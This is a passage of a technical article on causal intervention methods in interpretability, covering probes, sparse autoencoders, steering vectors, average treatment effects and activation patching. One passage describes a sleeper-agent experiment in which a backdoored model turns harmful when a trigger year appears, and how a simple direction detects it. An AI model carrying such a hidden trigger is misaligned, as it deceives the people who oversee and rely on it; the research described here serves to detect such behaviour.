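# Causal intervention methods for testing whether internal model features steer behaviour

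## Features, behaviour and why correlation is not enough

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes a very large number of intermediate values along the way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of these internals, search the values for features, which are patterns that seem to represent something a person could name, such as a famous bridge, a flattering tone or a request the model should refuse. Causal intervention methods test whether a feature influences what the model does. The experimenter changes the feature during a run, lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run.

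Researchers find features by recording a network's internal activity on many texts and looking for a pattern that varies with the behaviour of interest. Finding such a pattern does not show whether the network would have behaved differently without it, so causal tests are needed.

### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is a value that a network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers use the word for both single numbers and vectors of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At every token position, a transformer carries a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of the residual stream as a shared channel that every component reads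 from and writes to.

A layer has two parts. Its attention module moves information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

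where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the stream at any layer equals the starting representation of the token plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. A late layer can therefore use something that an early layer wrote long before. Nothing in the architecture forces it to.

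Individual coordinates of these vectors make poor features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly look for directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, if a direction $\phi$ represents a concept, then the projection $\phi^\top h$ should measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the stream should push the model's behaviour towards it. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

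Researchers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for any subspace of the network's representations and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. The looser definition suits an experiment better because it does not assume the causal effect being tested.

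### Where candidate features come from

Researchers usually obtain a candidate from a probe, from a difference of means, or from a sparse autoencoder.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. They run the network on labelled texts, record the activation $h$ at one layer, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property $W$ can be a single row of weights, and that row is a direction in activation space. A probe with enough capacity can fit almost anything, so careful studies train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. Barez and colleagues describe this difference, known as selectivity, as a guard against probes that succeed through their own capacity. It offers no protection against the possibility that the network ignores what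 the probe has found.

A difference of means needs no classifier. To get a candidate for refusal, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over matched prompts with which it complies:

$$r_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{refuse}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{comply}].$$

The method looks crude but can predict behaviour very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, sets off a harmful policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues derived the direction from contrasts as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or by no. When they compared triggered with untriggered prompts, the triggered one scored higher along this direction in more than 99% of pairs. They attribute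 this to the distance between the two groups of activations, which was so large that many different directions would separate them. This separation helps anyone building a detector, but it is also a reason to doubt that this particular direction affects the model's behaviour, since so many others would have predicted it equally well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a concept in mind. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

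$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of coordinate $i$, $f_i(x)$ is a number, zero or positive, that gives its strength, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

and the penalty drives most of the strengths to zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million coordinates, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token, and each accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder, up to about a third, lay outside the dictionary altogether.

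SAE coordinates are unlabelled, so researchers, or a language model they use, read the texts on which each coordinate is most active and propose a name. In the largest SAE, one coordinate's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker activations on similar bridges and other monuments.

All these procedures use activations recorded during ordinary runs. A probe predicts labels from the activations, a difference of means compares their averages between two sets of inputs, and an SAE reconstructs them. In their basic form, none of these methods tests how changing the candidate feature affects the output.

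### Prediction without influence

A hidden unit can help predict a network's output without influencing it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. The output therefore copies the second unit, and the other two have no effect on it.

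When the input digits are 1, 2 and 3, the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit correctly recovers $i+j$, the sum of the first two digits, on every input. But overwriting that unit with 100 leaves the output at 6, because the output layer does not use it.

The idle unit even predicts the output. If the digits are independent and each value from 0 to 9 is equally likely, the correlation between $i+j$ and $i+j+k$ is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. Someone with only the recordings could easily mistake the idle unit for an important part of the addition. The correlation arises because $i$ and $j$ feed both the idle unit and the unit that affects the output.

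In statistics, a common cause like this is called a confounder, and large networks can contain many of them. Joshi and colleagues note that even if activations at some layer predict refusals accurately, earlier layers may be encoding a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. Suppose an early layer detects the names of poisons and writes the result into the residual stream. One later component copies the result into a direction in the middle of the network, and another separately uses it to produce a refusal. The middle direction would then be active before nearly every refusal of a question about poison, but erasing it would not affect the refusals. With more prompts, we could estimate the correlation more precisely, but we still could not tell whether the direction causes refusals or only shares a cause with them.

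A candidate feature may also be mislabelled. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed because the activations encode which word is present, and words largely determine their category. A successful intervention does not rule out this error. Changing the direction might well change the output, but the researcher could attribute the effect to grammar when it comes from word identity.

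The gap between prediction and influence also appears in full-sized models. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, adopt the term "predict/control discrepancy" for it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that removing SAE features that mattered only to a truth probe flipped about 6% of a model's true-or-false answers. The figure was up to 27% for features that the model's own output was also sensitive to.

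### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and a founder of modern causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to refusal as follows.

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
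|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer go along with refusal? | A classifier can read refusal off this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have led to refusal? | That change would have produced refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

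A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Here $y = 1$ means the model refuses, $y = 0$ means it complies, and $h$ is the representation at the chosen layer. The associational claim is that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, which means that knowing $h$ improves a guess about $y$. The interventional claim compares the baseline $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where the do-intervention sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and the rest of the computation runs as usual.

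The two expressions look alike but can lead to opposite conclusions. Conditioning on $h$ selects runs in which $h$ took a certain value, along with whatever caused that value earlier in the network. Setting $h$ disconnects it from those earlier causes. In the invented poison example, selecting runs with a high value on the middle direction gives many refusals, because those runs have poison in the prompt. If we set the direction high on a request for a soup recipe, the model still provides the recipe.

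An intervention that changes the refusal rate demonstrates one way to influence refusal on the prompts tested, but the network may have other mechanisms that produce it. Most steering experiments don't investigate further and summarise the change as an average treatment effect, the mean outcome with the intervention minus the mean outcome without it.

The counterfactual level concerns a single run that has already happened. Given an observed prompt, representation and output $(x_0, h_0, y_0)$, where $y_0$ is a harmful compliance, the question is which $\tilde{h}$ would have turned that output into a refusal. Neural networks seem to offer an advantage over people here. As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a researcher can run the same input through the same model under any intervention, whereas a patient cannot both take a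 drug and not take it. Joshi and colleagues still place most such experiments at the level of intervention, because they think a counterfactual needs a structural model that specifies how the relevant variables depend on one another and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

Much of this disagreement depends on what "it" refers to in "had it been different". With the sampling randomness held fixed, a rerun shows what the network would have produced on that prompt had this vector been different. A real change in the concept would normally have altered many other activations, so the rerun does not show what would have happened had the concept been different.

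In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as saying more than their methods support. They rated the strength of each claim largely by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure measures loose wording more than false findings.

### From recording to intervening

By 2018 researchers were using probes to adjust a language model's hidden states and observing the effect on its grammar. Vig and colleagues then applied causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In their worked example, a model continuing "The nurse said that" gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities became 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept the original prompt, set individual neurons or attention heads to their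 values under the altered prompt, and measured how much of the shift each produced. A year later Geiger and colleagues used similar swaps to test hypotheses about a network's whole algorithm, in a method called causal abstraction. If a network computes $x+y$ at some location before adding $z$, then running it on 1, 2, 3 with that location's state taken from a run on 4, 5, 6 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They found that a language model fine-tuned for logical inference partly matched the algorithm they had proposed for it. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues intervened on SAE features in a production model. They distinguished the claim that a feature's named concept is reliably present when the feature is active from the claim that changing the feature produces the relevant behaviour. Their best-known demonstration, a version of Claude steered with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, was vivid but,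 as Bhalla and colleagues observe, qualitative.

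## The quantity being estimated: outcomes with and without the intervention

A steering test compares a network's outputs with and without a change to a feature. To turn the comparison into a number, the researcher must choose a change, a set of prompts and an outcome to measure. In statistics, the estimand is the quantity that would exactly answer the researcher's question, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability studies often leave the estimand implicit.

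### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, with one equation for each variable that the system computes. Variables that arrive from outside are exogenous. A neural network already has this form. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the example of a network with two hidden layers. Each layer applies its own function to the result of the one before, so the whole network computes

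$$Y = f_3\big(f_2(f_1(X))\big).$$

The input $X$ is exogenous, and each function gives the equation for one of the other variables, which are the two sets of hidden activations and the output $Y$. Once $X$ has a value, the equations determine the rest. An epidemiologist has to guess at equations like these, but a researcher with a network's weights can run them.

The operation $do(h := v)$ replaces the equation that normally computes $h$ with the fixed value $v$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the digit-adding network from the previous section, the output copies a hidden unit that holds $i+j+k$. Setting that unit to 100 on the input 1, 2, 3 changes the output from 6 to 100, an effect of 94. In general the effect is $100-(i+j+k)$, so it depends on the input even for this simple intervention.

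Steering usually adds a vector to an activation instead of overwriting it, so the new value of $h$ depends on the prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) covers both adding and overwriting by defining an intervention as replacing one structural equation with another.

### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome on prompt $i$ with the intervention and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome without it. These are the prompt's potential outcomes. If the outcome label is 1 when the output shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not, the effect on that prompt,

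$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0),$$

is 1 when steering brings the behaviour about, −1 when steering removes it, and 0 when the label stays the same. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of these effects over a set or distribution of prompts $D$:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)] = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}[Y_i(1)] - \mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}[Y_i(0)].$$

In a medical trial, researchers observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes, either with the drug or without it. They therefore cannot observe $\tau_i$, the drug's effect on patient $i$. To estimate the average effect, they assign the drug at random, which makes the two groups comparable on average, and subtract the untreated group's mean outcome from the treated group's.

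A network can run on the same prompt with and without the intervention, so a steering experiment doesn't need random assignment, and differences in prompt difficulty cannot explain a difference in outcomes.

The two runs must match in everything except the intervention. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) intervened on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, along a direction associated with asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The original unsteered outputs came from a hosting company's optimised version of the model, so Jalal-Kamali generated new ones locally. The new output had a different label from the old one on 2 of 50 prompts, without any intervention. If the unsteered outputs used for comparison had come from the hosted version, changes like these would have counted as effects of steering.

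### An example with 30 prompts

Suppose a researcher runs 30 prompts once in each arm and labels the 60 outputs. The behaviour appears in 6 unsteered outputs and 12 steered ones. Matching the outputs by prompt gives this table:

| | Behaviour when unsteered | No behaviour when unsteered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Behaviour when steered** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **No behaviour when steered** | 2 | 16 | 18 |
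| **Total** | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The estimate of the ATE is

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{12}{30} - \frac{6}{30} = \frac{8-2}{30} = 0.20,$$

or 20 percentage points. Only the 10 prompts whose label changed contribute to it. Eight gained the behaviour, two lost it, and the other 20 contribute zero.

The totals of 6 and 12 don't determine the rest of the table. If all 6 prompts that showed the behaviour without steering had kept it, 6 others would have gained it. If all 6 had lost it, 12 others would have gained it. The estimate would be 20 points in either case, so a paper that reports only the two rates doesn't show which happened, and a developer deciding whether to use the intervention would want to know.

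If the outputs involve no randomness and the labels are correct, 20 points is the exact ATE for these 30 prompts. It is an estimate of the ATE for the larger collection the prompts came from. A later section discusses how far off that estimate might be.

### What random sampling of tokens changes

Language models usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute. Ravfogel and colleagues fit this into a structural causal model by separating the computation from the noise. If $\ell_t(w)$ is the network's raw score, or logit, for token $w$ at step $t$, the token produced is

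$$w_t = \underset{w}{\arg\max}\,\big[\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\big],$$

where the $U_t(w)$ are independent random numbers from a distribution known as the Gumbel. Choosing the highest total reproduces the model's token probabilities exactly. The noise $U$ is exogenous, and once it has a value the whole text follows from the prompt.

A prompt now has a probability of showing the behaviour in each arm, $p_i(1)$ and $p_i(0)$, and the ATE is the average of $p_i(1)-p_i(0)$. One output per prompt in each arm still gives an unbiased estimate of the ATE, but the paired table becomes harder to interpret. Suppose steering does nothing and every prompt has a 20% chance of showing the behaviour in either arm. If the noise is independent between arms, the two outputs will disagree on $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of prompts, or about 10 out of 30. The example above had as many disagreements, although here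 they would split evenly on average. The two prompts that lost the behaviour in that example may therefore have lost it by chance.

Researchers can remove some of this noise by using the same random numbers in both arms. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied the method for comparing different models. Two identical copies of a model can disagree on many prompts if each has its own random numbers, but they never disagree if they share them. For scores $R_1$ and $R_0$ they show that

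$$\mathrm{Var}[R_1(U) - R_0(U')] = \mathrm{Var}[R_1(U) - R_0(U)] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[R_1(U), R_0(U)],$$

where $U'$ is an independent draw. Sharing the noise leaves the mean difference unchanged and reduces the variance whenever the two scores tend to rise and fall together. On standard benchmarks it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. They expect the largest gains between similar models, which should suit a network and its steered version, though they did not test steering.

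The gain probably shrinks in long outputs. Once one token differs, the two runs continue from different texts, and the differences accumulate. When Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome and reused the original noise, its continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences also changed, typically by 10–15% in edit distance. They also note that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but differ on what would have happened in a particular run. A different sampler with the same token probabilities could therefore change the cells of the paired table without changing the ATE.

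Jalal-Kamali used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, instead of sampling, so any difference between the outputs comes from the intervention. But greedy decoding can change the quantity being estimated. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one of them counts as the behaviour, and steering raises its probability from 20% to 40%. The effect is 20 percentage points under sampling but zero under greedy decoding, because the other token is still more probable. If the probability instead rises from 45% to 55%, the effect is 10 points under sampling and 100 under greedy decoding. A greedy experiment can therefore overstate or understate the effect that users of a sampled model would see.

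The remaining option is to generate several outputs per prompt and average them. For the difference $\Delta$ between the arms on a randomly chosen prompt, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid i]\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big(\mathrm{Var}[\Delta \mid i]\big).$$

The first part comes from real differences between prompts and the second from sampling. Generating more outputs per prompt reduces only the second part, but that can help a great deal. In Wang's comparisons of pairs of models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half of that due to sampling. The proportions may differ for steering.

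### The prompts and the intervention are part of the estimand

Asiaee writes the target of an interpretability experiment as an expectation over two declared distributions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim D \times \Pi}\,[Y(X,I)].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions. If the experimenter uses one fixed intervention, $\Pi$ puts all its weight on that one. The choice of $\Pi$ can change the result greatly, so the claim that a simplified network "matches the original under intervention" is ambiguous unless $\Pi$ is given. Asiaee built a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped the same internal coordinates between two images in both networks. When each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on about 98% of predictions. When the chance was 50%, they agreed on 56%.

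In steering, the most obvious choice is the coefficient. Without steering, Llama asked a clarifying question on 40% of Jalal-Kamali's 50 test prompts. At coefficients of 3, 6 and 12 the rate rose to 50%, 60% and 86%, for effects of 10, 20 and 46 points. At −3, −6 and −12 it fell to 16%, 4% and 0%, for effects of −24, −36 and −40 points. A paper therefore can't report the direction's effect without giving the coefficient. The effect of −40 points also depends on the prompts, because a rate that starts at 40% can't fall by more than 40 points, and on prompts where the model never asks a question the rate can't fall at all.

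Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested how steering results carry over to other prompts. They used 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a trait such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. They extracted a steering vector for each trait from ordinary prompts, then tried it on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer on the original prompts tended to be easy to steer on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B. But the effects were smaller on average on the altered prompts, and some vectors carried over poorly. An ATE measured on one set of prompts therefore gives some indication of the ATE on another, but it can't replace measuring the second ATE directly.

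### Differences, ratios, log-odds and recovery

The same two rates can give quite different impressions depending on the scale. For the 30-prompt example:

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Risk difference | 0.40 − 0.20 | 20 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.40 / 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Change in log-odds | ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.20/0.80) | 0.98 |

The risk difference is the ATE for a yes-or-no outcome, and it is the easiest measure to interpret in practice. If steering raises the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 40%, about 20 more outputs in every 100 show the behaviour. The risk ratio is 2, but it would also be 2 for a rise from 1% to 2%, which adds only one output in every 100. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. In the first example, outputs without the behaviour fall from 80% to 60%, which gives a ratio of 0.75 from the same data. The ratio is undefined if the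 behaviour never occurs in the unsteered arm.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur. Log-odds treat both outcomes symmetrically, since counting the absence of the behaviour only reverses the sign. They are also convenient for language models. For two possible answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \ell(a) - \ell(b),$$

because the step that converts logits into probabilities divides both by the same total. Tan and colleagues used this logit difference as their outcome, partly because they expected it to respond more linearly than a probability to a change in activations. It detects small movements that leave the chosen answer unchanged. For the same reason, a large shift in logits may make no visible difference to the output. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%.

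On the log-odds scale, the average effect across prompts can differ from the effect on the overall rate. Suppose half the prompts show the behaviour 10% of the time and half 90% of the time, and steering adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of each. The probabilities become 23% and 96%, so the overall rate rises from 50% to about 60%, a change in log-odds of only 0.39. Both figures are correct, but 1 is the effect on each prompt and 0.39 is the population-averaged effect. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) measured how inserted expressions of certainty affect whether models correct themselves. It estimated population-averaged effects, allowing for the correlation between several outputs on the same problem.

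Normalised recovery suits experiments that copy activations from one run into another. A common test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researcher measures a score $g$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", on this clean prompt and on a corrupted version of it. Then the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again with some activations copied from the clean run. Asiaee defines the recovery as

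$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If the scores are 4 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2.5 after copying, the recovery is 3.5/5, or 70%. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, restoring just three attention heads gave an average recovery of 96%, against 97% for a set of 13.

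Recovery makes prompts with different baseline scores comparable, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. When those scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can produce a recovery of 0 or 100%. Truncating the values also makes a harmful intervention look like one with no effect. Asiaee accepts this because the statistical guarantees require bounded scores and because extreme values may come from abnormal internal states. Checking whether an intervention is harmful on some prompts requires the untruncated values.

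### Opposite and partial effects

An ATE of 20 points may mean that steering raises the probability by 20 points on every prompt. It may also mean a rise of 40 points on half of them and no change on the rest. In general, if a share $w_k$ of the prompts belongs to group $k$,

$$\text{ATE} = \sum_k w_k\, \text{ATE}_k,$$

and a large effect in one group can make the whole look affected.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an SAE feature that seemed important to the Mary-and-John task on average across all the sentences. The sentences followed two templates. The person who will receive the drink is named first in one ("Mary and John") and second in the other ("John and Mary"). The feature's activations showed that it played a part only in the second template. The average was correct for the mixture of sentences tested,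 but it was wrong to conclude that the feature supports the task in general.

The same intervention can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Tan and colleagues applied each steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and, for each prompt, fitted a line to the logit difference. A negative slope meant that steering towards the trait made the model less inclined to choose the matching answer. They called such prompts anti-steerable, and in several datasets almost half of the prompts were. Question format explained part of the variation. For some traits the vectors worked better when the matching answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B, even though the training data contained both labels equally often. In other datasets most of the variation remained unexplained.

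These reversals can't be sampling noise of the kind described above, because Tan and colleagues read the logits directly and sampled no tokens. But they include very small shifts, since any negative slope counts as a reversal.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later found similar results with the same Llama model. It tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to extract the vectors. All seven had a positive average effect over 36 datasets, but steering moved about a third of the test prompts in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions, which suggests that some traits do not correspond to a single direction in the model.

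Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering moved some prompts the wrong way even in the datasets where it worked best. In the six most steerable datasets, the average logit difference rose by between 2.12 and 3.15, but between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way. A rise of 2.12 multiplies the odds by about eight. In the six least steerable datasets, about half of the prompts moved the wrong way, and the average effect was sometimes negative.

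Such frequent reversals may be particular to these multiple-choice tests and older models. When Jalal-Kamali removed the clarifying-question direction from Llama 3.3 70B, the number of outputs that asked a question fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. The model stopped asking a question on 14 prompts and started asking one on 2. On the other half of the prompts, with a direction fitted to the first half, it stopped on 18 and started on none. But this experiment counted only whether each output asked a question, so it would have missed any prompt on which the model became slightly more likely to ask one but still did not.

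The informal note recommends reporting the variance across prompts next to the mean. This helps, but a high variance does not show why the effect differs between prompts. Breaking the results down by template or answer format can be more informative, if the researcher chooses the groups before seeing the results. Removing awkward prompts until the variance falls would make the effect look consistent by changing the population of prompts it describes.

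## Ways to change a feature: adding, clamping, removing and swapping

An experimenter can raise a feature by a fixed amount, set it to a chosen value, remove it, or replace its value with one from another prompt. These operations can have very different effects on the same feature.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at one token is $h=(5,0)$ and the feature is the direction $d=(0.6,0.8)$, which has length 1. The projection $d^\top h$ is 3, so the activation is the sum of $3d=(1.8,2.4)$ and a remainder, $(3.2,-2.4)$, at right angles to $d$.

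### Adding a vector

The simplest operation adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

With $\alpha=2$ the activation becomes $(6.2,1.6)$. Its projection rises from 3 to 5, and the remainder does not change. Another token with a projection of 1 would end at 3, because adding moves every activation by the same amount.

Adding tests whether more of the feature is sufficient to produce the behaviour. This test works best on prompts where the behaviour is normally absent. A positive result applies only to the amount added, which may be far more than the feature reaches on ordinary text.

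### Setting an SAE coordinate

Clamping sets one coordinate of a sparse autoencoder to a chosen value $c$. An SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly, so $h=\hat{h}+\varepsilon$, where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ the error. If the coordinate currently has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the clamped activation is

$$h' = \hat{h} + (c-f_i)\,d_i + \varepsilon = h + (c-f_i)\,d_i.$$

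Suppose an SAE reconstructs the activation $h=(5,0)$ as $(4.6,0.3)$, with a strength of 2.5 on the direction $d$, leaving an error of $(0.4,-0.3)$. Raising the strength to 6.5 moves the reconstruction to $(7.0,3.5)$, and adding the error back gives $(7.4,3.2)$, which is $h+4d$. Without the error, the activation would change from $(5,0)$ to $(4.6,0.3)$ even if the strength stayed at 2.5, and an experimenter comparing the result with an ordinary run would mistake that change for an effect of the feature.

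As the formula shows, clamping is a form of adding in which the amount depends on the token. If a token's coordinate is already $c$, clamping leaves it unchanged. Some researchers instead raise a coordinate by a fixed amount, which is the same as adding its direction. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with a single coordinate at one layer of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, and switched its output from English to another language in up to 90% of cases.

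*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compared adding with clamping for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low. Adding averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088, with a narrower gap in the larger model. Both scores are poor, so the comparison mostly shows that the two methods are not interchangeable.

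Another problem with clamping is that the SAE may not return the value $c$ when run on the new activation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found this problem with a set of 147 SAE features for subject–verb agreement, the grammar behind "the nurse is" and "the nurses are". They tried the formula above and an alternative that searched for an activation on which the SAE would return the requested values almost exactly. When they gave plural prompts the feature values from singular ones, the formula reproduced 95% of the normal difference in verb preference, while the alternative reproduced only 80%. Later layers take their input from the residual stream, not from the SAE, so an activation that matches the requested SAE values more closely need not work better in the network.

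### Removing a direction

Removing a direction, also called ablation, sets its projection to zero or to its average value $m$ over a dataset:

$$h' = h - (d^\top h)\,d \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (d^\top h - m)\,d.$$

In the example, setting the feature to zero leaves $(3.2,-2.4)$. If its mean is 1, setting it to the mean leaves $(3.8,-1.6)$. Both methods test necessity, meaning whether the behaviour still occurs without the feature, so they should be used on prompts that normally produce the behaviour.

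Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer replacing an activation with its mean to setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose the projection averages 20 on prompts that a model refuses and 10 on prompts that it answers. Setting it to zero moves it well below the average for answered prompts, so a fall in refusals might come from a strong push towards answering rather than from neutralising the feature.

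Setting an SAE coordinate to zero is yet another operation. In the example, it subtracts $2.5d$ and leaves a projection of 0.5, because other parts of the reconstruction also contribute along $d$. The amount removed may therefore differ between two papers that both report removing a feature.

### Swapping in a value from another prompt

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value from a run on a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter copies one activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum run and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer or component shows where the network handles the landmark. Swapping in activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would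 instead show where it handles the language, since the landmark is the same.

An experimenter can swap the whole vector or only its projection on a direction. For the projection,

$$h' = h + (d^\top h_{\text{source}} - d^\top h)\,d.$$

If the source prompt has a projection of −1, the example becomes $(2.6,-3.2)$.

Copying a whole activation vector can change a model's behaviour even when copying a single feature does not. Che and Li asked Gemma 2 2B questions about things with two names, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole activation at one token from the prompt with the common name into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of an SAE feature associated with familiar names changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so nearly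 all the useful information in that activation was outside the feature.

Removal and swapping both replace the projection with a new value, so they can share a scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far an intervention moves a value from its level on one prompt towards its level on a matched prompt of the opposite kind. If those levels are 3 and −1, the operations compare as follows:

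| Value written | New activation | Share of the gap crossed |
|---|---|---:|
| Dataset mean, 1 | (3.8, −1.6) | 50% |
| Zero | (3.2, −2.4) | 75% |
| Value from the other prompt, −1 | (2.6, −3.2) | 100% |

If a feature's level is 3 on one prompt and 2 on another, lowering it from 3 to zero changes it by three times the difference between the prompts. Removing a feature in the same way on every prompt therefore changes it by a different amount on each, and experimenters usually don't measure that amount.

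### Sufficiency and necessity can come apart

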